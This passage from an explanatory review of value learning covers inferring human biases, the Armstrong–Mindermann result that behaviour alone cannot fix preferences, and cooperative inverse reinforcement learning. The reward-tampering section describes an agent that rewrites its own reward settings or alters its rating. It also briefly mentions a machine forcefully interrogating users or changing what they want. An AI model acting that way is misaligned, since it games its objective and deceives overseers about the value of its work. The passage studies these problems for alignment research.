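All these methods require a researcher to choose the error in advance, and a wrong choice can be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, as people usually do. A machine that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

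Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the errors from data. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that if the planner can be anything, no amount of behaviour can determine the reward function, so some assumptions are still needed. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This is not enough, because a person who perfectly maximises a reward function behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimises its opposite. Shah and colleagues tried two ways to rule out such explanations. In one, they gave the machine the person's rewards in some tasks, and it learned the planner from those. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person is close to optimal, so they started with a model of an optimal planner and then adjusted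 it to fit the data.

The demonstrators were simulated agents in small grid worlds. One was optimal and the other five were biased: naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted agent, and two that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each had a version with random noise and one without. A neural network served as the planner. The score was the reward a machine would earn by acting on the reward function it inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. The table below averages the published results separately for the six demonstrators with noise and the six without.

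| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learns planner, starts near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was the safer choice when it was unclear whether the demonstrator was noisy. It helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the version with known rewards scored about 99%, against roughly 76% for assuming noisy rationality. But for demonstrators without noise, it was on average no better than assuming they were optimal, even though five of the six were biased. An exact planner that also assumed optimality did better than both, because the neural network only approximated planning, which hurt its performance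 more than its flexibility helped.

The method without known rewards also needed the assumption that the person is near-optimal. When the researchers removed the optimal starting point, its score fell to about 3%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, machines will need a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in the ones that psychologists know about. Better neural planners might allow machines to learn more of the biases from data, but they would still need some assumption about how competent the person is.

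### People who are still learning

A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. Ordinary IRL would treat those early choices as evidence of their tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) replace the assumption that the person is rational with the weaker assumption that their choices improve over time, and ask what a machine can then prove about their preferences.

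One version assumes only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward they lose by not always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The machine can then simply assume that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the machine's total loss is at most the person's total loss plus 1.

The guarantee is real, but the strategy amounts to imitating the person one step late. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that the machine cannot count on learning much more. Suppose someone watches a thriller every night. They have no regret whether they love thrillers and dislike everything else or like every genre equally. Each night, the machine's guess about their preferences will be substantially wrong in at least one of these cases, however long it has watched.

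The other version assumes that the person chooses by the exponential rule, using estimates of their own tastes that become accurate over time. Occasional choices of less-liked films now carry information. If the person watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, and β is 1, then thrillers are worth ln(60/30), or 0.69, more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(30/10), or 1.10, more than westerns. Early experiments distort these percentages, but they make up a shrinking share of the total. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the machine's average error also shrinks towards zero, as long as the person keeps choosing every option reasonably often. The result also requires that the machine knows β and that the person eventually learns what they like.

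The coffee drinker who never manages to quit satisfies neither version. Each lapse leaves them worse off, so their average regret never disappears. A machine that applied the exponential rule to their 15 coffees in 20 mornings would infer that coffee is worth ln 3, or about 1.10, more to them than going without.

### Demonstrators who are never optimal

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not model how people make mistakes. Instead, someone gives the machine an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator could be losing. The machine keeps every reward function under which all of the demonstrators stay within their limits. Each new demonstrator can rule out more reward functions, but the true one always remains if the limits are correct.

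They prove two results about how good the list becomes. The first is that the truly optimal behaviour is nearly optimal under every reward function left on the list, provided that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that behaviour and their limits are tight. The second requires that, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator's behaviour rules it out, which in turn requires that demonstrator's limit to be nearly exact. It does not require any demonstrator to come close to optimal behaviour.

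The second result allows a machine to learn from people who are each good at one thing. In a grid world with 20 hidden shortcuts, each simulated demonstrator knew only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the best behaviour under the inferred reward function dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. Under maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often. A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one arithmetic tool, and the trained model preferred a fully correct answer to a slightly wrong one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

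The weak point is how to set the limits on a person's average loss from error. Suppose that drinking coffee is either one unit better or one unit worse than abstaining. Someone who drinks it on 15 of 20 mornings loses an average of 0.25 units a morning if they want coffee, and 0.75 if they want to abstain. A limit of 0.5 leaves only the wish for coffee, while a limit of 0.8 leaves both possibilities. No limit leaves only the wish to abstain, so if that is what the person wants, identifying it would require observing them in other situations, or observing other people with the same goal. If nobody knows the limits, the researchers suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the model's performance. This is reasonable for arithmetic but harder for a person's private wishes.

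### What the machine must know beforehand

Supporters of this approach accept that a machine needs assumptions to infer goals from behaviour. Kim, Jeong and colleagues, for example, state that inferring a reward function requires an assumption about how the person plans. Supporters argue that these assumptions are largely about human psychology, so researchers can use measurements to improve them, and that a machine can keep several explanations open while the evidence is ambiguous.

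This is convincing for some of the assumptions. Psychologists can study how steeply people discount, how persistent their habits are and how far ahead they look, especially in games where the rules fix the goal. Other assumptions concern how well people's behaviour serves their goals. The method of Reddy and colleagues and one of the methods of Shah and colleagues need tasks with known rewards. Shah and colleagues' other method and Laidlaw and Dragan's method need people to be close to optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method needs learners who end up choosing well, and the method without optimal demonstrators needs a correct limit on each person's losses. In a game, the score can supply this information, but someone would have to decide whether the coffee drinker's mistakes were the fifteen mornings with coffee or the five without.

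## Why some hold that behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants

Even a machine that could predict what the coffee drinker would do in every possible situation could not tell which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the same problem applies to all human desires. They prove that an observer cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone without assuming something about how people turn desires into actions. They also argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

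This is worse than the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, which shrinks as the observer sees the person in more environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to identify the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. But Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann drop.

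### Any desire fits any behaviour

Like Shah and colleagues, they describe a person as a reward function R plus a planner p that turns R into a policy. The pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p turns R into π. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π, so that p(R) = π whatever R is. They call the proof trivial, but the theorem means that an observer who allows for every possible planner cannot rule out any desires.

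Suppose someone drinks coffee on weekdays but not at weekends. With two kinds of day and two choices, there are four possible policies. If each choice on each kind of day has a reward of 0 or 1, there are 16 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible planners. For any given reward function, a quarter of these planners produce the person's actual policy. An observer who initially considered every planner equally likely would therefore learn nothing about what the person wants from watching them.

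### Five explanations of one routine

Most of those planners are absurd, and an observer would like a reason to ignore them. Suppose the person actually wants to abstain every day but gives in to a craving on weekdays. The table compares this explanation with four others that fit the same routine.

| Explanation | How the person chooses | What the person wants | The weekday coffee is |
|---|---|---|---|
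| Lapsing | Has coffee on weekdays regardless, does what they want at weekends | To abstain | A mistake |
| Indifferent | Follows the routine regardless | Nothing | Neither right nor wrong |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do whatever they do | What they want |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do the opposite of whatever they do | A mistake |
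| Lapsing, reversed | Has coffee on weekdays regardless, does the opposite of what they want at weekends | To drink coffee | What they want |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. The indifferent explanation sets every reward to zero and builds the routine into the planner. The greedy explanation builds the routine into the rewards, which are 1 for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy explanation negates both the greedy planner and its rewards, so it describes someone who always wants the opposite of what they do and always fails to get it.

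Economics has an explanation much like the greedy one. Rawat and Rust point out that if an economist sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability, the model will fit any behaviour perfectly. If someone drinks coffee on 75% of mornings, coffee gets a reward of −0.29 and abstaining gets −1.39, but these rewards contain no information beyond how often the person drank coffee.

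The last explanation in the table comes from a method that works on any pair of planner p and reward R. The reversed planner −p does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Applying −p to −R therefore gives the same policy as applying p to R, because the two minus signs cancel. If (p, R) describes a careful driver who wants to avoid collisions and nearly always does, (−p, −R) describes a driver who wants to crash and nearly always fails to.

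### Why simplicity does not exclude them

When many theories fit the data, a scientist would normally choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of an object. In the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's prior probability.

They argue that no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy in one short step. But a few lines of code are enough to turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, for example by adding "ignore the rewards and do this". The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits can be.

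The reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Searching for the smallest number takes as much code as searching for the largest, and a list of penalties is as long as a list of rewards. So simplicity gives no general reason to believe the driver wants to avoid crashes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. If it needed 100 more bits, its prior probability would be about 10³⁰ times lower. Their main reason is that this explanation has to specify how far each bias shifts each decision. In 2004, for example, Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This is anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. A full account of a shopper would have to specify how much of each bid came from anchoring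 and how much from taste, and why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In a short 2021 restatement, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does.

They add that people disagree about what is rational. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice between particular gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people's judgements vary this much, some details of any division into desires and errors must come from whoever made it.

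This is the weakest part of the case, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. An explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the brain represents desires and then acts on them imperfectly, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might also represent desires and act on them imperfectly, and dividing it into planner and reward would add almost no length. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people have looked for a simple route from behaviour to desires for thousands of years without success. That failure is some evidence for the conjecture, but people have also failed to write short programs for many things that may have them.

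The answer matters because small differences in program length make large differences in probability. Twenty bits is tiny compared with the length of a program for all of human behaviour, but it changes the odds by a factor of about a million. If the sensible explanation were twenty bits shorter than the degenerate ones, Occam's razor would strongly favour it, though the reversed pair would still be a problem.

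The proofs also depend on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the string "0" stands for the correct planner and reward function and every other pair needs an enormous program. The lengths of the shortest programs in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the degenerate and reversed pairs add only a few bits. They leave the limit on the number of bits to intuition. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, complained that the constant in the submitted version could be large but expected the central claim to hold.

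Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs stay simple if the measure also counts running time. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the rewards alone, fails too, because each degenerate pair has one very simple half. Requiring both halves to be similarly complex would still allow a mixture, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest. However, in a note to Armstrong's informal version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it suggestive, but not conclusive, about the methods that machine learning researchers use to favour simple models.

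### How much a machine could lose

If behaviour leaves every reward function possible, a machine cannot find even a cautious policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which studies machines whose reward signals may be wrong. In one of their examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any signal could be wrong in any way, the robot cannot determine which reward is accurate, the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to human behaviour, which they treat as a distorted signal of what a person wants.

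The machine's regret is how much less reward its policy earns than the best policy would, under the true reward function. The result is that for any policy, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Suppose a machine decides whether to serve coffee on each of 20 mornings. Under the first reward function, each morning with coffee is worth 1 and each morning without it is worth 0. The second function swaps these values. If the machine serves k coffees, its regret is 20 − k under the first function and k under the second. The two regrets add up to 20, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. The machine can guarantee a regret of no more than 10 by serving coffee on half of the mornings. The largest possible regret is 20.

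This is a worst-case bound that applies only if the machine cannot rule out the reversed reward function, so it doesn't show that a real assistant would lose half of the possible reward. If the machine had good reason to be 95% confident that the person wanted coffee, it could serve coffee every morning with an expected regret of only 1. The bound shows that this confidence has to be based on something other than behaviour.

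### What the machine needs as well

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the missing information must come from *normative assumptions*. These are judgements about what counts as a mistake or a true desire, and observation alone cannot supply them. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise, with behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward function as the "ought".

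The comparison is helpful but not exact. Whether someone wants to give up coffee seems to be a fact about them, even if it is hard to establish. An observer makes the value judgement by calling the coffee a lapse and deciding to help the person abstain.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes Hume's point further, arguing that more data about choices cannot close the gap between what people chose and what they ought to choose. It also argues that even the assumption that human values form a utility function, a single scale for ranking outcomes, is a hidden value judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful. They see many options between assuming that people are noisily rational and assuming nothing but simplicity, and they hope that a few assumptions will let a machine infer the rest from enough data.

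Armstrong and Mindermann suggest basing these assumptions on the fact that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, gives examples that a designer could label for the machine, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". A companion post, also called *Learning human preferences*, adds assumptions about how minds work: preferences change more slowly than beliefs, a sudden change in preferences usually comes with a personal crisis, and a red face and shouting indicate anger.

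It is not clear how many assumptions a machine would need. In the comments on Armstrong's informal version, one reader argued that a few obvious ones would do. The reader had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, though they could have stabbed themselves. Under the anti-greedy explanation they wanted to be stabbed, so this example alone seems to rule it out. Armstrong agreed that particular explanations are easy to exclude. The assumption that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational excludes all three degenerate pairs. But many other wrong explanations remain, and Armstrong expects that excluding them one by one would amount to writing out human preferences by hand. The reader asked him to rule out more than one obvious constraint before deciding that the problem was hard. The disagreement is still open because neither had a way to count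 the assumptions required.

### People read one another's wants

Supporters of modelling human error point out that people routinely distinguish desires from mistakes. If the theorem implied that this was impossible, something would be wrong with it.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people can infer what others want from their behaviour. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, the two researchers infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, a 2020 post by Armstrong, suggests that these assumptions came from human evolution, and that we would misjudge the motives of aliens however much we knew about them. If so, a machine could not work out the assumptions by intelligence alone, but it might learn them from us.

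Armstrong points out that it is circular to have a machine with no normative assumptions learn them by reading what people have written about desires and mistakes. To such a machine, a psychology paper is just more human behaviour. The machine may predict perfectly that someone would write the paper without treating it as true, just as we can predict a dishonest politician's speech without believing it. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough for the machine to learn what people mean by "preference" and "bias", and it can then use everything else that people have written. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this, so the machine would do well on the labelled examples and go badly wrong beyond them. For example, a person who pays more for chocolate after hearing a high number looks formally very similar to one who enjoys chocolate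 more after hearing a high number.

Today's language models can discuss lapses and regrets fluently, which supports the optimistic scenario. But people have often described ordinary lapses, so judging cases that people have not discussed, or on which they disagree, is the harder test for a machine.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, supply the missing information more directly. They train a neural network to infer rewards from behaviour, using examples labelled with the true rewards instead of a theory of human error. The network scores close to the best possible on the benchmark that Shah and colleagues used to test learned planners. Their guarantee requires demonstrators to behave the same way in training and in use, and somebody must know the true rewards for the training examples. Those rewards are easy to know if a robot is reaching for an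 object, because the designer chose the goal. For the coffee drinker, the label "wants to abstain" would itself be a normative assumption.

### Real observers have more than a policy

Another reply is that nobody has to rely on actions alone, because we can ask people what they want, and perhaps one day read it from their brains.

Asking people what they want helps less than it might seem to, because a policy covers everything a person does, including what they say. To treat "I'm trying to quit" as evidence of a desire to quit, the machine must assume that the person is sincere and knows what they want, a mild assumption that most of us would make.

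Looking inside the brain adds information to what we learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two desires are opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call. If we could see Alice's reasoning, we could check whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence.

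However, this works only if we know which parts of her reasoning represent the cards and which represent Bob. The other *Learning human preferences* post compares this to reading a program with all the variable names removed. We can see how the parts connect, but we could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing what the program does.

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives an example in which even complete knowledge of an agent's program does not settle what the agent wants. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which the agent presses another button. It may like the first button and be coerced by the switch, it may like the second button and be freed by the switch, or the switch may change what it likes. Nothing in the program favours one of these descriptions. One could reasonably object that such a simple agent has no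 desires to discover, and that a person's brain probably contains much more evidence of what the person wants. Still, the example shows that someone can see how a mechanism works without knowing what it is for.

Richer records of behaviour raise a similar difficulty. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Before a machine can infer anything about the pilot's values, it has to decide whether a reflex counts as an action that reveals them, and the video does not show the mental processes that would settle this.

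De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes to infer some of a person's values from their other values. If someone values their health and knows that coffee is ruining it, they have a reason to value abstaining. This could let a machine infer values well beyond those shown in the behaviour it has seen. The method requires some known values to start from, and it relies on de Font-Reaulx's claim that human values have a rational structure.

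### Useful help may not need a unique answer

A machine may not need to know exactly what a person wants. Another NIPS reviewer made this objection, noting that existing IRL methods perform well enough even though they are not guaranteed to recover the true reward function. Rawat and Rust provide some support from economics. Behaviour alone does not identify a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor, but in some cases every combination of these that fits the data gives the same prediction about a new situation. Economists can then trust that prediction without knowing which combination is correct.

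This is a good reply when the aim is to predict what people will do. But Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that we may also ascribe preferences to people so that we can satisfy them, and that the best description for one purpose need not be the best for the other. All five explanations of the coffee routine predict coffee on Monday, but they have different implications for whether a helpful machine should make it.

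Even if a machine couldn't settle on one explanation of a person's behaviour, it could still help if the remaining explanations agreed about what to do. Someone who wants coffee and someone who wants to give it up would both want the machine to put out a fire in the kitchen. But each explanation has a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite and systematically acts against their own wants. In those versions the person wants the kitchen to burn, so the machine must first assume that people are not systematically bad at getting what they want.

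## The view that the machine's fixed objective should be the person's reward

A machine can correctly infer that someone wants coffee and still go wrong by trying to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a two-part solution. First, the designer gives the machine a permanent objective, to maximise a particular person's reward, and the machine learns only what that reward is. Second, the designer treats helping as a cooperative game between the person and the machine, in which the person may act differently because the machine is learning from them.

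### Keep the objective, change the estimate

In the first step, the person's reward function R contains an unknown quantity θ (theta), which stands for whatever the machine does not know about their preferences. The machine's belief, b, assigns a probability to each possible θ. For a single decision in state s, the machine takes the action a with the highest expected reward for the person:

Σ b(θ) · R(s, a; θ), summed over every possible θ

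Suppose a cup of coffee is worth either 1 or −1 to the person. If the machine assigns a 75% probability to 1, the expected value of a cup is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the machine makes one. If new evidence lowers the probability to 40%, the expected value falls to −0.2 and the machine stops making coffee, although its objective is unchanged. The machine gains nothing by drinking the coffee itself, because R measures only how good things are for the person. Supporters hope that uncertainty about θ will also give a machine a reason to let people correct it or switch it off.

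Making the person's reward the machine's fixed objective keeps the machine from adopting the person's desires for itself, but the machine can still misread what the person wants. If someone is trying to quit coffee and the machine infers from their lapses that they want to keep drinking it, it will serve them coffee.

### Reward and the signal of reward

"Reward" often means a number that a machine receives, such as a rating, a score or a count of likes. A person's actual reward is how good an outcome is for them, whether or not anyone records it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call these the observed and the intended reward. A machine can often influence the observed reward directly. If its objective is a high rating for the morning coffee, altering the rating may work better than improving the coffee.

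They illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Two squares hold the settings of the reward function, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and stepping on a square flips its setting between +1 and −1. The settings wrongly reward rocks at the start, but visiting the user's square corrects them. An ordinary optimal agent, which maximises the observed reward, sets both to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

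An agent that aims at the intended reward treats the settings and the user's corrections only as evidence of what that reward is. If it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal, and collects them. It would learn nothing about what the user wants by flipping the settings itself. Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning and count the proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as an example.

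They show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only reason to influence what the user tells it is to make the information more revealing. One assumption is that the reward does not depend on the user's reports themselves. Even then, a machine might seek information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user forcefully. The analysis also takes the intended task as fixed, so it does not cover a machine that changes what people want.

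A machine can also treat a written reward function as evidence of the true one. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a machine that assumes only that the written function leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer wrote it for. The machine then infers which true reward functions would make the designer likely to write that one. For instance, if there was no lava where the designer tested the robot, the written function gives little evidence about whether the robot should avoid lava.

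Hadfield-Menell reports tests of a version that combines several written functions. Thirty people used sliders to set the rewards for a simulated robot in five grid worlds. Each saw the route that a hidden reward function would produce and tried to reproduce that route. When they wrote a separate function for each world and the machine combined them, the robot lost less reward in 100 new worlds than when they wrote a single function for all five. They also finished faster with separate functions and rated the task as much easier, at 5.49 against 2.35 on a seven-point scale. The robot also did better when the machine treated the single function as evidence instead of optimising it directly, though separate functions remained better. A study with 60 people and a simulated robot arm had similar results. These results are encouraging, but the participants were copying a route on a screen, which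 is easier than expressing a wish of their own.

### Helping as a game

The second step addresses a different weakness of IRL. Standard IRL assumes that the person acts as they would if the robot were not there, so it leaves out teaching, questions and guided practice. Someone who makes coffee quickly and well while a robot watches is a poor teacher, because the robot will not find out where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the heat too long. A person who wants the robot to learn would explain the steps and open the cupboard. The robot might ask what a button does, or try making a cup with guidance.

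Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore defined a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Many researchers now call such games assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person and a robot preparing a meal together. The person wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot doesn't know which meal the person wants. The table lists the parts of the game.

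| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both players see | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| A_H and A_R | Actions open to the person and to the machine | Prepare one unit of an ingredient, or wait |
| T | Probabilities of the next state, given the state and both actions | Whatever the two prepare becomes ready |
| Θ | Possible values of θ, which only the person sees | Sandwich or soup |
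| R | The shared reward, which depends on θ | 1 for the right meal, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | Starting probabilities, which both players know | Nothing ready, and even odds between the meals |
| γ | Discount factor | A meal that comes sooner is worth more |

At the start, θ is drawn at random and revealed only to the person. On each turn, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, with no bonus for teaching or learning. The person still has a reason to teach, and the robot to learn, because a better-informed robot will earn more reward for both.

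The idea of a machine that helps with a goal it cannot see is older. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014; first version 2007) models a person who picks a hidden goal at the start of each task and an assistant that observes their actions and tries to reduce their work. In one test, 12 graduate students had to fetch objects in a grid where every move required opening a door, and the assistant tried to open the right door first. With its help, they took 51% to 55% fewer actions than the minimum they would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to guess which of eight recipes the person was following, it saved 54% to 64%.

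Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment. The person follows a fixed policy, which may be a poor one, and the assistant works around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the person a player who can choose a policy with the machine's learning in mind, which gives the person a reason to teach.

### What the machine needs to remember

Solving an assistance game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. When two players each have private information, this is usually extremely hard, because each must track what the other might believe, including beliefs about beliefs. An assistance game is simpler because the only private information is θ.

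Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees everything both players see but does not know θ. On each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The person, who knows θ, applies the rule. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same expected reward, so the coordinator's best policy also solves the game.

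The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which a single agent cannot see the whole state. Here, only θ is hidden. In any POMDP, an agent can act optimally using only its current belief about the state. Every assistance game therefore has an optimal pair of policies in which the machine uses only the visible state and its belief about θ. For example, a machine that has seen someone choose coffee three times and tea once can forget which morning they chose tea, as long as it keeps the resulting probability of 88%.

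The person's part of this solution is more demanding, because their best action depends on the machine's current belief as well as on the state and θ, so they must keep track of that belief.

### Why expert demonstrations can be the wrong ones

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that the best demonstration isn't always the one with the highest immediate reward. A person acts once, then a robot acts once. The person can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

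An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 the expert is indifferent, and in the example makes one of each. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Since the rewards are linear in θ and the robot will learn nothing more, it should act as though θ were 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, while 90 staples would be worth 45.

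Now let θ be 0.49, so that the person very slightly prefers staples.

| Person makes | Immediate reward | Robot makes | Reward from the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The person gives up 0.02 at once by making one of each, but gains 4.10 from the robot's turn. The robot's conclusion that θ is exactly 0.5 is slightly wrong, but it leads to the right action.

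The person should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554), whereas the expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Making two staples leads to a total of 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The two totals are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives the lower limit, and the upper limit follows by symmetry.

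If the robot knows that the person will follow this new rule, its own choices stay the same. Two staples now imply an average θ of about 0.22, which still favours 90 staples, and one of each still implies an average of 0.5. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's, meaning that it gets the most reward possible given what the other does. In the original pair, IRL is the robot's best response to an expert who ignores it, but the expert could get more reward by taking the robot's use of IRL into account.

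The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but the average loss here is tiny. The two rules differ for about 11% of the possible values of θ, and switching to the better one raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3. In practice, experienced users have a reason to depart from the behaviour the machine expects, and designers of such systems should plan for this.

### Teaching a simulated robot to navigate

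Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid to see how much teaching could matter in a larger task. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered the robot while it learned. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The reward in each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a particular point on the map. The robot was given the locations of the points but not the weights, which it estimated using maximum-entropy IRL.

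The researchers compared two demonstrators on 500 randomly sampled sets of weights. The expert demonstrator simply collected as much reward as possible. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ with the highest value of

θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

θ is the list of true weights and φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path, so the first term is the path's reward. φ_θ is the list of totals that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with those weights. The second term penalises paths that would mislead the robot, and η sets the size of the penalty. In one example with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas.

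Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages. Lower numbers are better in both rows.

| | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in the inferred rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With 3 features, teaching almost eliminated the robot's regret (the reward lost by acting on a wrong estimate). With 10 features, teaching cut regret by 73% but reduced the error in the inferred rewards by only 13%. The robot learned enough to act well in this world without learning much more about the reward function as a whole, so it might do worse in a different world.

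In a further test, the researchers varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that assumes perfection predicts the same path for many different reward functions, so the demonstrator cannot show it which one is right.

Both players in these tests were computer programs. The instructive demonstrator knew the exact weights and how the robot would interpret each path, which no human teacher would know. The results show that good teaching would help a robot that uses IRL, but not whether people would teach this way.

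### The cost of computing a solution

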